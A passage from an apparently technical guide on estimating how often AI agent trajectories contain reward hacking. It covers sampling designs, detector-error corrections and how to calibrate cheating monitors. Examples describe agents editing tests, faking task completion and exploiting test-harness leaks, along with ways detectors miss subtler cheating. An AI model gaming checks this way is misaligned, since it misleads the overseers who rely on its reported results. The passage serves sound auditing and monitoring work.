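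Spreading a fixed number of labels over more tasks, with fewer attempts at each, reduces the error from clustering. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, when variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. In the audit above, labelling two attempts at each of 5,000 tasks would lower the bound from 0.2% to 0.04%.

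Tasks seldom contribute equal numbers of attempts. Stevenson's version of the formula for unequal clusters replaces m with (CV² + 1) times the average cluster size, where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If tasks average 20 attempts with a standard deviation of 20, the design effect at ρ = 0.3 rises from 6.7 to 12.7, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.38%. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* describes a more conservative choice, which is to replace m with the size of the largest cluster.

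### When the sample cannot reveal ρ

An auditor who finds no contamination can't estimate the within-task correlation, ρ, from the sample. Every label is the same, so the variance is zero between and within tasks, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The auditor has to take ρ from earlier audits or assume a value.

When the correlation within clusters, ρ, can't be estimated, one option is to report the bound for a range of values of ρ. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* had to use a range because its final dataset no longer recorded which of 12 sections each of the 536 participants belonged to. Its effective sample size would be 373 if ρ were 0.01 and 100 if ρ were 0.10. Auditors have the same problem when a trajectory dataset has lost its task and checkpoint identifiers.

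The cautious fallback is to use the number of tasks as the sample size. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the general rule that the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters as their members become more alike. If no contamination is found in 500 tasks, the upper bound is 0.6%, whatever the value of ρ. This assumes tasks of similar size. If sizes vary widely, the 0.6% limits only the share of tasks that are contaminated, and a few very large contaminated tasks could hold more than 0.6% of the trajectories.

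Counting tasks also gives too low a bound if the flaw occurs at a higher level, such as the environment. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 25 randomly chosen environments, and a faulty grader would affect every task in its environment. The sample then contains only 25 independent pieces of evidence about faulty graders, and the bound is 11%, because the 25 environments were drawn from many that nobody examined. If the dataset contains only 25 environments, the auditor can sample tasks from all of them, so chance no longer determines which environments the audit covers.

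### Sampling each part of the dataset

Stratified sampling divides a dataset into parts, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. For trajectories, the natural strata are the environment, the stage of training and the source, such as a particular model or supplier. Contamination rates often differ between these strata. In one incident with Anthropic's Claude, described later, the affected episodes clustered late in training. Auditors can also form strata from a detector's scores, as a later section explains.

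Suppose all the contamination is in 2% of the data, such as one environment with 20,000 of the million trajectories. A uniform sample of 3,000 would include about 60 trajectories from that environment. If all 3,000 are clean, the upper bound on contamination is 0.1% for the whole dataset but about 5% for that environment. Both bounds allow roughly 1,000 contaminated trajectories. Someone who later trains on that environment alone would be relying on about 60 labels. Mandap and colleagues make the same point about detectors of AI-written text, where a guarantee for the pooled population does not carry over to a subgroup.

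Moving a few hundred labels changes this at little cost:

| Labels in the 2% | Labels in the 98% | Bound for the 2% | Bound for the 98% | Bound for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,940 | 5.0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 600 | 2,400 | 0.50% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The last column assumes no finds anywhere and comes from a single calculation for the whole audit. If stratum h has a rate π_h and the auditor draws n_h labels from it, the chance of finding nothing is about exp(−Σ n_h π_h), which stays above 5% only while Σ n_h π_h is below 3. Within that limit, the overall rate is highest when all the contamination sits in the stratum that the auditor sampled most thinly for its size. With W_h for a stratum's share of the dataset, the bound is therefore

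overall bound ≈ 3 × (the largest value of W_h / n_h)

Sampling in proportion to size makes W_h / n_h the same everywhere and gives back 3/n.

When an audit is likely to find contamination, the aim is a precise estimate. The standard method is to allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to W_h × √(π_h(1 − π_h)), where W_h is the stratum's share of the dataset and π_h is its expected contamination rate. Suppose the auditor expects a rate of 5% in a suspect environment that makes up 2% of the dataset and 0.027% elsewhere, for an overall rate of about 0.126%. About 640 of the 3,000 labels should then go to the suspect environment. This lowers the standard error of the overall estimate from 0.065% to 0.037%, about as much as tripling the sample would. Stratifying while keeping the labels proportional to stratum size lowers it by only about 2%. The gain depends on a guess about where the contamination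 is, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise, provided that the auditor weights the results by W_h.

The weighting matters because the sample overrepresents the suspect environment. Suppose the auditor finds 30 contaminated trajectories among 600 from that environment and one among 2,400 from the rest. The suspect environment then makes up 20% of the sample but 2% of the dataset. The raw contamination rate is 31 in 3,000, or 1.03%. Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of the dataset gives 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.042%, or 0.14%.

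Claims about several strata at once need stricter bounds. If ten strata each have a 95% bound, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40% when the samples are independent. Auditors usually correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the strata. With equal shares, ten strata get 0.5% each, and the zero-find bound rises from 3/n_h to 5.3/n_h. The shares can be unequal, but the auditor has to fix them before seeing the results. Mandap and colleagues give an example with two independent tests, where assigning the whole 5% to whichever result looks stronger raises the real error rate to 9.75%.

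The same division gives a valid overall bound when there are finds. In the example with 31 finds, the 97.5% upper bounds are 7.1% for the suspect environment and 0.23% for the rest. Their weighted sum, 0.37%, is an overall upper bound with at least 95% confidence, because each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time.

### Trajectories that nobody could have drawn

All these methods need a sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws. The list omits runs that crashed before saving a log, attempts that a filter discarded and episodes that the developer never recorded. The audit cannot select these, so no formula extends the bound to them. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with crime reports. Finding no burglaries is strong evidence that burglary is rare if the reports cover 99% of a population, but not if they cover only 10%.

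Without further assumptions, the auditor has to count every missing trajectory as contaminated. If 1% of the trajectories are missing and the upper bound on contamination in the other 99% is 0.1%, the bound for the whole dataset is about 1.1%. Even thousands of labels on the recorded trajectories cannot bring it below 1%. The missing trajectories may well differ from the rest, because an agent that tampers with its environment may also break the logging.

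Which missing trajectories matter depends on what the rate is meant to measure. Attempts that a developer discarded before fine-tuning can't influence the model, so they don't belong in the fine-tuning dataset's contamination rate. In reinforcement learning, an episode can update the model and then be lost from the logs, so it belongs in the rate even though nobody can read it. Trajectories with missing endings are harder to notice because they are still listed. A reviewer who sees only the first half of an attempt may label it clean when the agent edited the tests in the second half. Trajectories like this need their own label, such as "undetermined", and their own count.

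Mustahsan and colleagues kept runs that timed out and scored them as wrong, so that every run stayed in the denominator. An audit can do the equivalent by comparing the number of runs the training system launched with the number on the list, and publishing the difference beside the bound.

### Why extending an audit breaks the bound

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a dataset's contamination rate is below 0.1% and plans to read 2,995 trajectories, but one of them is contaminated. With one find, the upper bound drops below 0.1% after about 4,740 trajectories, so the auditor keeps reading to that number. If there is a second find, the auditor continues to about 6,290, and if there is a third, to about 7,750.

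Each of these sample sizes would be right if the auditor had fixed it in advance, but trying them in turn gives the dataset several chances to pass. A dataset with a true rate of 0.1% wrongly passes at the first attempt 5% of the time. Allowing one extension raises that chance to almost 8%, and allowing three raises it to almost 11%. With no limit on extensions, any dataset at that rate would eventually pass.

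If the auditor expects to extend the sample only once, splitting the 5% error allowance between the two checks is enough. With 2.5% for each, the dataset passes after about 3,700 trajectories if all are clean, or after about 5,600 if one is contaminated. Open-ended audits need a confidence sequence, a series of bounds recalculated after every label. The chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop at any point for any reason.

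Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such sequences from an imaginary game. For an upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate rate m, such as 0.1%, and start with a capital of 1 to bet that the true rate is lower.
2. Before each draw, choose a stake s, the share of the capital to lose if the next trajectory is contaminated. The stake may depend on earlier labels.
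3. Draw a trajectory at random and label it. If it is contaminated, multiply the capital by 1 − s. If it is clean, multiply the capital by 1 + s × m/(1 − m). With half the capital at stake and m = 0.1%, each clean trajectory adds 0.05%.
4. If the capital ever reaches 20, rule out the rate m permanently.
5. Play the same game for every other candidate rate with the same labels. The upper bound is the lowest rate ruled out so far.

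If the true rate is exactly m, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, regardless of the length of the run or the number of looks. If the true rate is above m, the game is unfavourable and the chance is even lower.

The price is a larger audit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the stake at half or three quarters of the capital. With a constant stake at either cap, the approximate number of labels needed to show a rate below 0.1% is:

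| Contaminated trajectories found | Size fixed in advance | Betting three quarters | Betting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 5,800 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,700 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 9,500 | 10,100 |

A larger stake needs fewer labels when the data are clean, but it does badly when the true rate is close to the target. In the running example, where the rate is 0.126% and the target is 0.2%, a gambler who keeps staking three quarters would usually go broke before reaching 20. The best constant stake is 1 − π/m, here 37%, and it would typically need about 19,000 labels. A fixed-size audit would have an even chance of success with about 10,000. Nobody knows the best stake beforehand, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give rules that adjust it to the labels seen so far.

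Even so, betting needs far fewer labels than some older methods that also avoid assumptions about the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound from 1963, uses the worst-case variance of 1/4, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, while a yes-or-no property at a rate of 0.1% has a variance of about 0.001. Hoeffding's bound would need about 1.5 million clean labels to show a rate below 0.1%, even with the audit's size fixed in advance.

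In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas start from a prior over the number of contaminated items in a finite set and update it after each draw. They rule out any number whose prior probability is at least 20 times its updated probability. The 95% guarantee holds for any prior that gives every possible number some weight, as long as the analyst chooses the prior before seeing the data. A poorly chosen prior only makes the bounds wider.

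They suggest a uniform prior for analysts who have no idea of the answer, but it requires many labels when contamination is rare. An auditor would need about 12,400 clean labels to rule out a contamination rate of 0.1%. A prior equivalent to Beta(1, 1,000), with a mean near 0.1%, reduces that to about 4,700. A developer who is optimistic about its own data can therefore use such a prior to shorten the audit without weakening the guarantee, which is not true of the Bayesian limits in the previous section.

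Both constructions rely on drawing in random order, so an auditor who reads 20 attempts at one task before moving to the next violates their assumptions. The betting method can still be used if the auditor draws tasks at random and enters the contaminated share of each task's attempts as one round, because the method accepts any value between 0 and 1. If tasks have equal numbers of attempts, this gives a valid bound on the contamination rate per trajectory with no assumption about ρ. However, each clean task counts as only one clean label, so an auditor who bets half the capital needs about 6,000 clean tasks to show a rate below 0.1%.

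## Correcting the flagged fraction for the detector's errors

An auditor who knows a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate can work back from the flagged fraction, q, to the contamination rate.

The detector flags a share Se of the contaminated trajectories and a share FPR of the clean ones. Adding the two kinds of flag gives

q = Se × π + FPR × (1 − π)

which rearranges to q = FPR + (Se − FPR) × π. As π rises from 0 to 1, the flagged fraction rises in a straight line from FPR to Se. Solving for π gives

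π = (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

The numerator subtracts the flags that a clean dataset would produce, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for contaminated trajectories the detector missed. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Machine-learning researchers also call it the adjusted count method. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses it under that name to correct a language model's verdicts on how often other models express authoritarian views.

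In the running example, subtracting the false positive rate of 0.5% from the flagged 0.6% leaves 0.1%. Dividing by 0.795 (0.8 − 0.005) gives 0.126%, or about 1,260 trajectories.

The correction can also raise a rate. False alarms and misses cancel out when π equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − Se), which is 2.4% for this detector. The flagged fraction is too high when π is below that value and too low when π is above it. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives an example from Poland in which the correction raised the rate of the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* from 16.5% of tests positive to a prevalence of 18.64%.

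The estimate of 0.126% depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight change in the false positive rate has a large effect:

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected contamination rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 0.45% | 0.19% |
| 0.5% | 0.126% |
| 0.55% | 0.06% |
| 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.7% | −0.13% |

An auditor who believes the false positive rate is 0.4% would report twice the true contamination, and one who believes it is 0.6% would report none. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming 0.6 instead of 0.8 raises the estimate only to 0.17%, and assuming 0.9 lowers it to 0.11%.

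*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, applies the formula to agent trajectories. A mechanical check establishes some violations, and a judge known to flag too much reviews trajectories where that check isn't enough. The main results are the mechanical count and the uncorrected combination of the check and the judge. The benchmark reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, which seems appropriate for a number that can vary this much.

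### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice, the auditor estimates sensitivity and the false positive rate from a calibration set, whose trajectories have both a reference label and the detector's verdict (the next section covers how to build one). If the calibration set has m₀ clean trajectories and m₁ contaminated ones, and the detector scans n trajectories, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

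Var(π) = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se − FPR)²

Each term in the square brackets is the variance of one estimated input, multiplied by the square of its influence on the answer. Suppose the detector raised 10 false alarms on 2,000 clean calibration trajectories and caught 80 of 100 contaminated ones. The terms are then:

| Term | Source of the uncertainty | Size | Standard error from this term alone |
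|---|---|---|---|
| q(1 − q)/n | chance variation in the number of flags | 0.000000006 | 0.010 percentage points |
| (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ | false positive rate estimated from 2,000 clean trajectories | 0.0000025 | 0.198 percentage points |
| π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ | sensitivity estimated from 100 contaminated trajectories | 0.0000000025 | 0.006 percentage points |

The second term accounts for more than 99% of the variance. Multiplying the combined standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% half-width of about 0.39 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.26% to 0.51%. The detector scanned all 1,000,000 trajectories, but scanning ten million would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 10 false alarms. Raising the lower end above zero would take about 20,000 clean calibration trajectories.

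Like the textbook interval for a proportion, this one does badly when the counts behind it are small. Lang and Reiczigel published an improved version in 2014, which researchers have since used in surveys of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes. The interval takes four steps:

1. Add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each half of the calibration set. The false positive rate becomes 11/2,002 and the sensitivity 81/102.
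2. Adjust the flagged fraction in a similar way, by adding 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged trajectories. With a million trajectories this changes almost nothing.
3. Put the adjusted values into the Rogan–Gladen formula and the variance formula.
4. Shift the centre slightly to allow for the way errors in sensitivity and the false positive rate bias the estimate, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and cut off anything outside 0 to 100%.

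For the running example, the result is an interval from 0 to 0.47%. The first step alone moves the centre from 0.126% to about 0.06%, because one extra false alarm in about 2,000 trajectories halves the estimated contamination.

### Why false positives dominate when contamination is rare

An error in the false positive rate (FPR) affects every clean trajectory, while an error in sensitivity (Se) affects only the contaminated ones. A small error in FPR changes the corrected rate by (1 − π)/(Se − FPR) times the error. For a small error in Se, the multiplier is π/(Se − FPR), which is smaller by a factor of (1 − π)/π, or 794 in the running example.

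Content moderation has the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the language model that labels the content has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, about half of its positives are wrong and the measured share is 90% too high. If the model instead missed half of all violations but had no false positives, the measured share would be 50% too low. Missed violations can lower the measured share by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by much more than that when the true share is small. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

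Dobi and colleagues publish the uncorrected share by default, and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. The running example is far above that threshold, with a false positive rate equal to 83% of the flagged fraction. The team also finds that false positives are usually borderline content and seldom harmless. If that holds for agents too, the false positive rate depends on where the written definition sets the boundary, and a small change in the definition could shift the corrected rate substantially.

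With contamination this rare, an auditor may do better to ignore the detector. Reading 2,000 random trajectories and counting the contaminated ones gives a standard error of 0.08 percentage points at the running example's rate. Using 2,000 clean labels to calibrate the detector gives a standard error of 0.20 points, even with a million trajectories scanned. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive when the corrected estimate beats plain human labelling with the same number of labels. For a detector with the running example's error rates, the contamination rate must be above about 1.1% and below 74%.

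That comparison applies only to this way of using the detector. Checking a sample of the detector's flags by hand uses the same scan much more efficiently, as a later section explains.

### Which trajectories to label for calibration

Lee and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2025, address the case where a language model grades other models' answers. The judge marks each answer correct or incorrect, and they want to estimate the share that human graders would call correct. The formulas are the same as for contamination, with "correct" in place of "contaminated". Lee and colleagues combine the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the Lang–Reiczigel interval and add a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels between correct and incorrect examples.

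The rule starts with a pilot of, say, ten examples of each kind, which gives rough values for the detector's error rates. For contamination, it then sets

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − Se))

In the running example the ratio is 26 clean trajectories for each contaminated one. The rule assumes a detector accurate enough for q to stand in for π, which fails when most flags are false. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of 140 to 1. For 2,000 labels the choices compare as follows:

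| Allocation | Clean | Contaminated | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 percentage points |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 1,926 | 74 | 0.40 percentage points |
| Exact minimum | 1,986 | 14 | 0.39 percentage points |

Either way, nearly all the effort goes to clean trajectories. The rule's mistake makes almost no difference, but 74 contaminated examples are still a better choice than 14, because a sample of 14 could easily leave a whole type of cheating that the detector never catches out of the average sensitivity. Finding even 74 isn't easy, though, because at a rate of 0.126% an auditor would have to read about 59,000 random trajectories.

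To test the method, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, grading 1,000 answers with 200 calibration labels. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate tested. However, the simulation tested no rates between 0 and 5%. Its false positive rate of 30% also produces about 30 false alarms in 100 negative calibration examples, while an auditor of rare contamination might have ten or fewer.

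A correction based on too few calibration labels can add more error than it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their estimated win rates in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and used 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, the uncorrected rates never gave the right order, while the corrected rates did in 37% of random splits. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the correction reduced how often the ranking was right from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected ranking was right 75% of the time and the uncorrected one 61%.

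They also claim that the estimator stays unbiased when the calibration set and the test data have different shares of correct answers. They kept the share at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed close to 50%, while the alternatives, including prediction-powered inference (covered in a later section), moved away from it. This is very useful when contamination is rare. A calibration set like the one above, with 74 contaminated trajectories in 2,000, has almost 30 times the dataset's contamination rate, but the formula still works because it uses sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

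The claim covers only that kind of shift. The detector must flag contaminated trajectories at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for clean ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that it clearly failed on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject exam for language models. Fiedler measured how well the judge, Mistral Large, separated right answers from wrong ones by subtracting its false positive rate from its sensitivity. The difference was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one of his comparisons, calibrating on one model's answers and applying the result to both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

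Reusing an old calibration set for a new batch of trajectories carries the same risk. If the false positive rate was 0.4% on last month's data and is 0.5% on this month's, correcting with the old rate doubles the estimated contamination. A larger calibration set from last month would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not remove this error.

### Estimates below zero

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the detector flags fewer trajectories than the estimated false positive rate alone would predict. This happens often by chance. With 2,000 clean calibration trajectories, an auditor of the running example would see 12 or more false alarms about 30% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero or negative. A calibration set with only 200 clean trajectories gives wilder results:

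| False alarms among 200 clean trajectories | Probability | Estimated contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.75% |
| One | 37% | 0.126% |
| Two or more | 26% | −0.51% or lower |

With 200 clean calibration trajectories, the corrected estimate is typically off by 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.47 points for the raw flagged fraction. Fiedler notes that Greiner showed in 2003 that correction can make estimates worse in disease surveys. In the running example, the correction starts to reduce the error at about 350 clean calibration trajectories.

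Since a rate can't be negative, most people replace a negative estimate with zero, as Lee and colleagues' code does. This clipping is reasonable for a single reported figure, but it biases averages. Suppose a developer checks many uncontaminated datasets, each with its own 2,000 clean calibration trajectories. The unclipped estimates average out to zero. Clipping sets the negative ones to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average rises to about 0.08%, or 800 contaminated trajectories per million.

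Clipping can also hide a faulty calibration. Suppose an auditor takes the false positive rate from another project, where the detector raised 100 false alarms on 10,000 clean trajectories, or 1%. With 0.6% of the new dataset flagged, the corrected rate is −0.51%, and the whole 95% interval lies below zero, which chance is unlikely to explain. The detector probably makes fewer false alarms on the new data, so the calibration doesn't apply and the dataset could hold any amount of contamination up to the limit set by the flagged fraction. After clipping, the estimate is 0 with an interval from 0 to 0, which looks like proof of a clean dataset. The veterinary consultancy Ausvet warns users of its online calculator for disease surveys, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, that an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. An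 auditor should report the unclipped estimate and interval next to the clipped ones.

### Detectors that barely separate the two groups

The denominator Se − FPR, known as Youden's J, measures how much more often the detector flags contaminated trajectories than clean ones. When J is zero, the detector flags both groups equally often, so q is the same whatever the contamination rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires sensitivity to exceed the false positive rate.

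Well before that point, a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. In the running example, J is 0.795, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate moves the estimate by about 0.13 points. If the detector caught only 10% of contaminated trajectories, J would be 0.095 and the same error would move the estimate by more than one percentage point, which is eight times the true contamination rate.

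Judges of this quality are common on hard tasks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two models' answers a person would prefer, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used 10% of the roughly 400 to 500 votes per comparison as calibration data. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and the 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide. In the tests by Einwiller and colleagues, the corrected share of authoritarian answers from one model, EuroLLM 9B, was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. These intervals are so wide because they include the uncertainty in the judges' error rates.

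J is also uncertain. Fiedler's estimate of 0.09 for Mistral Large had a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have done no better than chance. He recommends reporting J with its interval before any corrected rate. When contamination is rare, even a high J does not guarantee a precise corrected rate. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.5% has a high J but still gives the very uncertain estimate worked out above.

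### When the detector flags nothing

If q is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −FPR/(Se − FPR), which is zero at best. An upper bound is still possible if the detector has no false positives, or if a reviewer checks every flag and discards the false ones. A trajectory drawn at random then produces a confirmed flag with probability Se × π. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives

(1 − Se × π)^n = 0.05

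π ≈ 3 / (Se × n)

With a sensitivity of 0.8, a scan of 1,000 trajectories with no flags gives an upper bound of 0.375%, compared with 0.3% for error-free human labels. Bringing the bound below 0.1% takes a scan of about 3,750 trajectories with no flags, which costs very little. A million trajectories with no flags would bound the rate at about 4 per million. These bounds assume independent draws, so multiple attempts at the same task count for less.

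The calculation comes from veterinary surveys meant to show that a herd is free of disease. Vets can't test every animal and their tests miss some infections, so they choose a prevalence that would matter and test enough animals that a herd at that prevalence would almost certainly produce at least one positive result. In 1998 Cameron and Baldock published a formula that accounts for both an imperfect test and a herd of limited size. The same distinction between a fixed population and the process that produced it applies to trajectories. If the detector scans a whole dataset and misses each contaminated trajectory independently with probability 0.2, it has a 4% chance of missing both when there are two. Zero flags would then show with 95% confidence that the dataset contains at most one contaminated trajectory.

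Such strong claims depend on the sensitivity being right. An auditor who measured it by catching 80 of 100 contaminated trajectories should allow for the chance that it is lower. If the auditor splits the 5% error allowance equally between the sensitivity estimate and the bound, the lower limit for sensitivity is 0.71 and the bound rises from 3.75/n to 5.2/n. A bigger danger is that the dataset contains a kind of cheating that the detector can't recognise and the 100 examples don't include. The examples may all be test tampering, for instance. The detector's sensitivity to the missing kind is zero, so scanning more trajectories doesn't help.

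Zero flags are also suspicious when a detector normally raises false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, even 1,000 clean trajectories would produce no flags less than 1% of the time. The bound still holds, since false alarms make zero flags less likely at any contamination rate, but a broken detector is a more plausible explanation than a clean dataset.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a system that flagged nothing for such a reason. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in conversations of five to nine customer messages. A language model scored each conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it passed. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one test batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, including problems with the shopping cart's contents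 and with the step where a customer confirms an order.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a confirmation or cart problem, but the scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. None of the 125 notes affected the gate, because the developers built it to fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The zero therefore reflects how the developers set up the gate more than how well the judge detects bugs. Nobody measured how many of the judge's notes were correct, so its sensitivity and false positive rate remain unknown.

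Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human data, a lack of flags from the gate is no evidence about the true defect rate. This is compatible with the 3/(Se × n) bound, which requires evidence that Se is well above zero. The gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity to them could be anything from zero to about 13%, and with a sensitivity of zero there is no upper bound. Someone who had assumed a sensitivity of 0.8 would have concluded from the 100 unflagged conversations that at most 3.75% were defective. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations from the wider test set, without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The test conversations deliberately overrepresent difficult situations, so the rate among real customers may be lower. The human findings for the batch of 100 also come from a single analyst,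 but even if a few of the 23 were mistaken, the lack of flags would still be uninformative.

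## Measuring a detector's sensitivity and specificity

The rule of three also bounds a detector's false positive rate, where n is the number of clean trajectories the detector has scanned without a false alarm. Getting the bound below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean trajectories, far more than public benchmarks contain.

Harbor's RewardHackBench tests whether a language-model judge can recognise cheating in 1,000 recorded attempts by agents at command-line tasks. Most of the attempts contain cheating, and only 154 are clean. A judge that flags none of those 154 could still have a false positive rate of 1.9%, or 19,000 false alarms in a million clean trajectories.

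Harbor tested GPT-5.4 mini as a judge. It caught 366 of 370 attempts that cheated on the task itself and raised two false alarms on the 158 attempts without cheating (the clean ones plus four refusals), which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 3.9%. For cheating through a leak in the testing software, the judge raised no false alarms on 528 attempts, but 370 of those contained the other kind of cheating, so the result is weak evidence of how it treats honest work.

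When contamination is rare, an auditor can estimate a low false positive rate by running the detector on a random sample and reading only the trajectories it flags, because almost all of the sample is clean. In the running example, the detector would flag about 180 of 30,000 trajectories, and a reviewer would find about 150 of those clean, which gives a false positive rate of 150/30,000, or 0.5%. Strictly, the auditor should divide by the number of clean trajectories, but even if 1% of the sample were contaminated, this would change the estimate by only about a hundredth of its value.

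The sample has to come from the dataset under audit, because some kinds of honest work set off many more false alarms than others. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, argues that the hardest clean cases to classify are honest failures, where an agent's mistakes leave its visible score above its real progress. He built a small task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score for the share of orders it has marked complete. With one prompt and the full action log, a small monitor (Llama 3.1 8B) flagged none of 35 scripted honest episodes but 10 of 35 honest failures by a real agent. Calibrating on the scripted episodes would have given an upper bound of 8% on the false-positive rate, when the rate on real failures was 29%.

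### Finding contaminated trajectories to test on

Sensitivity is harder to measure because its denominator is the number of contaminated trajectories, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. In the running example, an auditor reading at random would have to read about 79,000 trajectories to find 100 contaminated ones. If the detector caught 80 of those 100, its sensitivity would be between 71% and 87%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 250 contaminated examples. Developers therefore look for contaminated trajectories elsewhere.

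Researchers can create known examples of cheating by scripting it themselves or by planting an opportunity to cheat and seeing which agents take it. Agents in *BAITBENCH* took the planted shortcuts in 21% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, which yields plenty of examples. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents HackBench, which combines natural and synthetic hacks in real agent trajectories and has audited labels for each command.

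Planted cases can be easier to detect than the ones an agent produces on its own. In Kezendirane's task, the agent can raise its score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used as a monitor, caught all 10 scripted examples of these two tricks. When an agent tried the same tricks on its own, Gemini caught between 6 and 11 of the 14 attempts, depending on the monitor's prompt and the evidence it received.

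Planted cases can also carry traces of how they were made. Terminal-Wrench is a collection of hacks on command-line tasks. Its builders told the agent in its prompt to cheat, then deleted that instruction and had a language model rewrite the agent's messages to hide it. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, checked the 3,632 rewritten trajectories and flagged 34% as still mentioning the instruction, using a check tuned to flag too many rather than too few. A detector could score well on such data by learning to spot those mentions.

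Past incidents avoid this problem because nobody staged them, but they include only cheating that someone noticed. Suppose half the cheating in a dataset is test tampering, which the detector catches 80% of the time, and half is something subtler, which it catches 10% of the time. The detector's real sensitivity is therefore 45%. If 95% of the recorded incidents are test tampering, the sensitivity measured on them is 77%. With a flagged fraction of 0.6% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the correction would then give a contamination rate of 0.13%, when the true rate is 0.22%.

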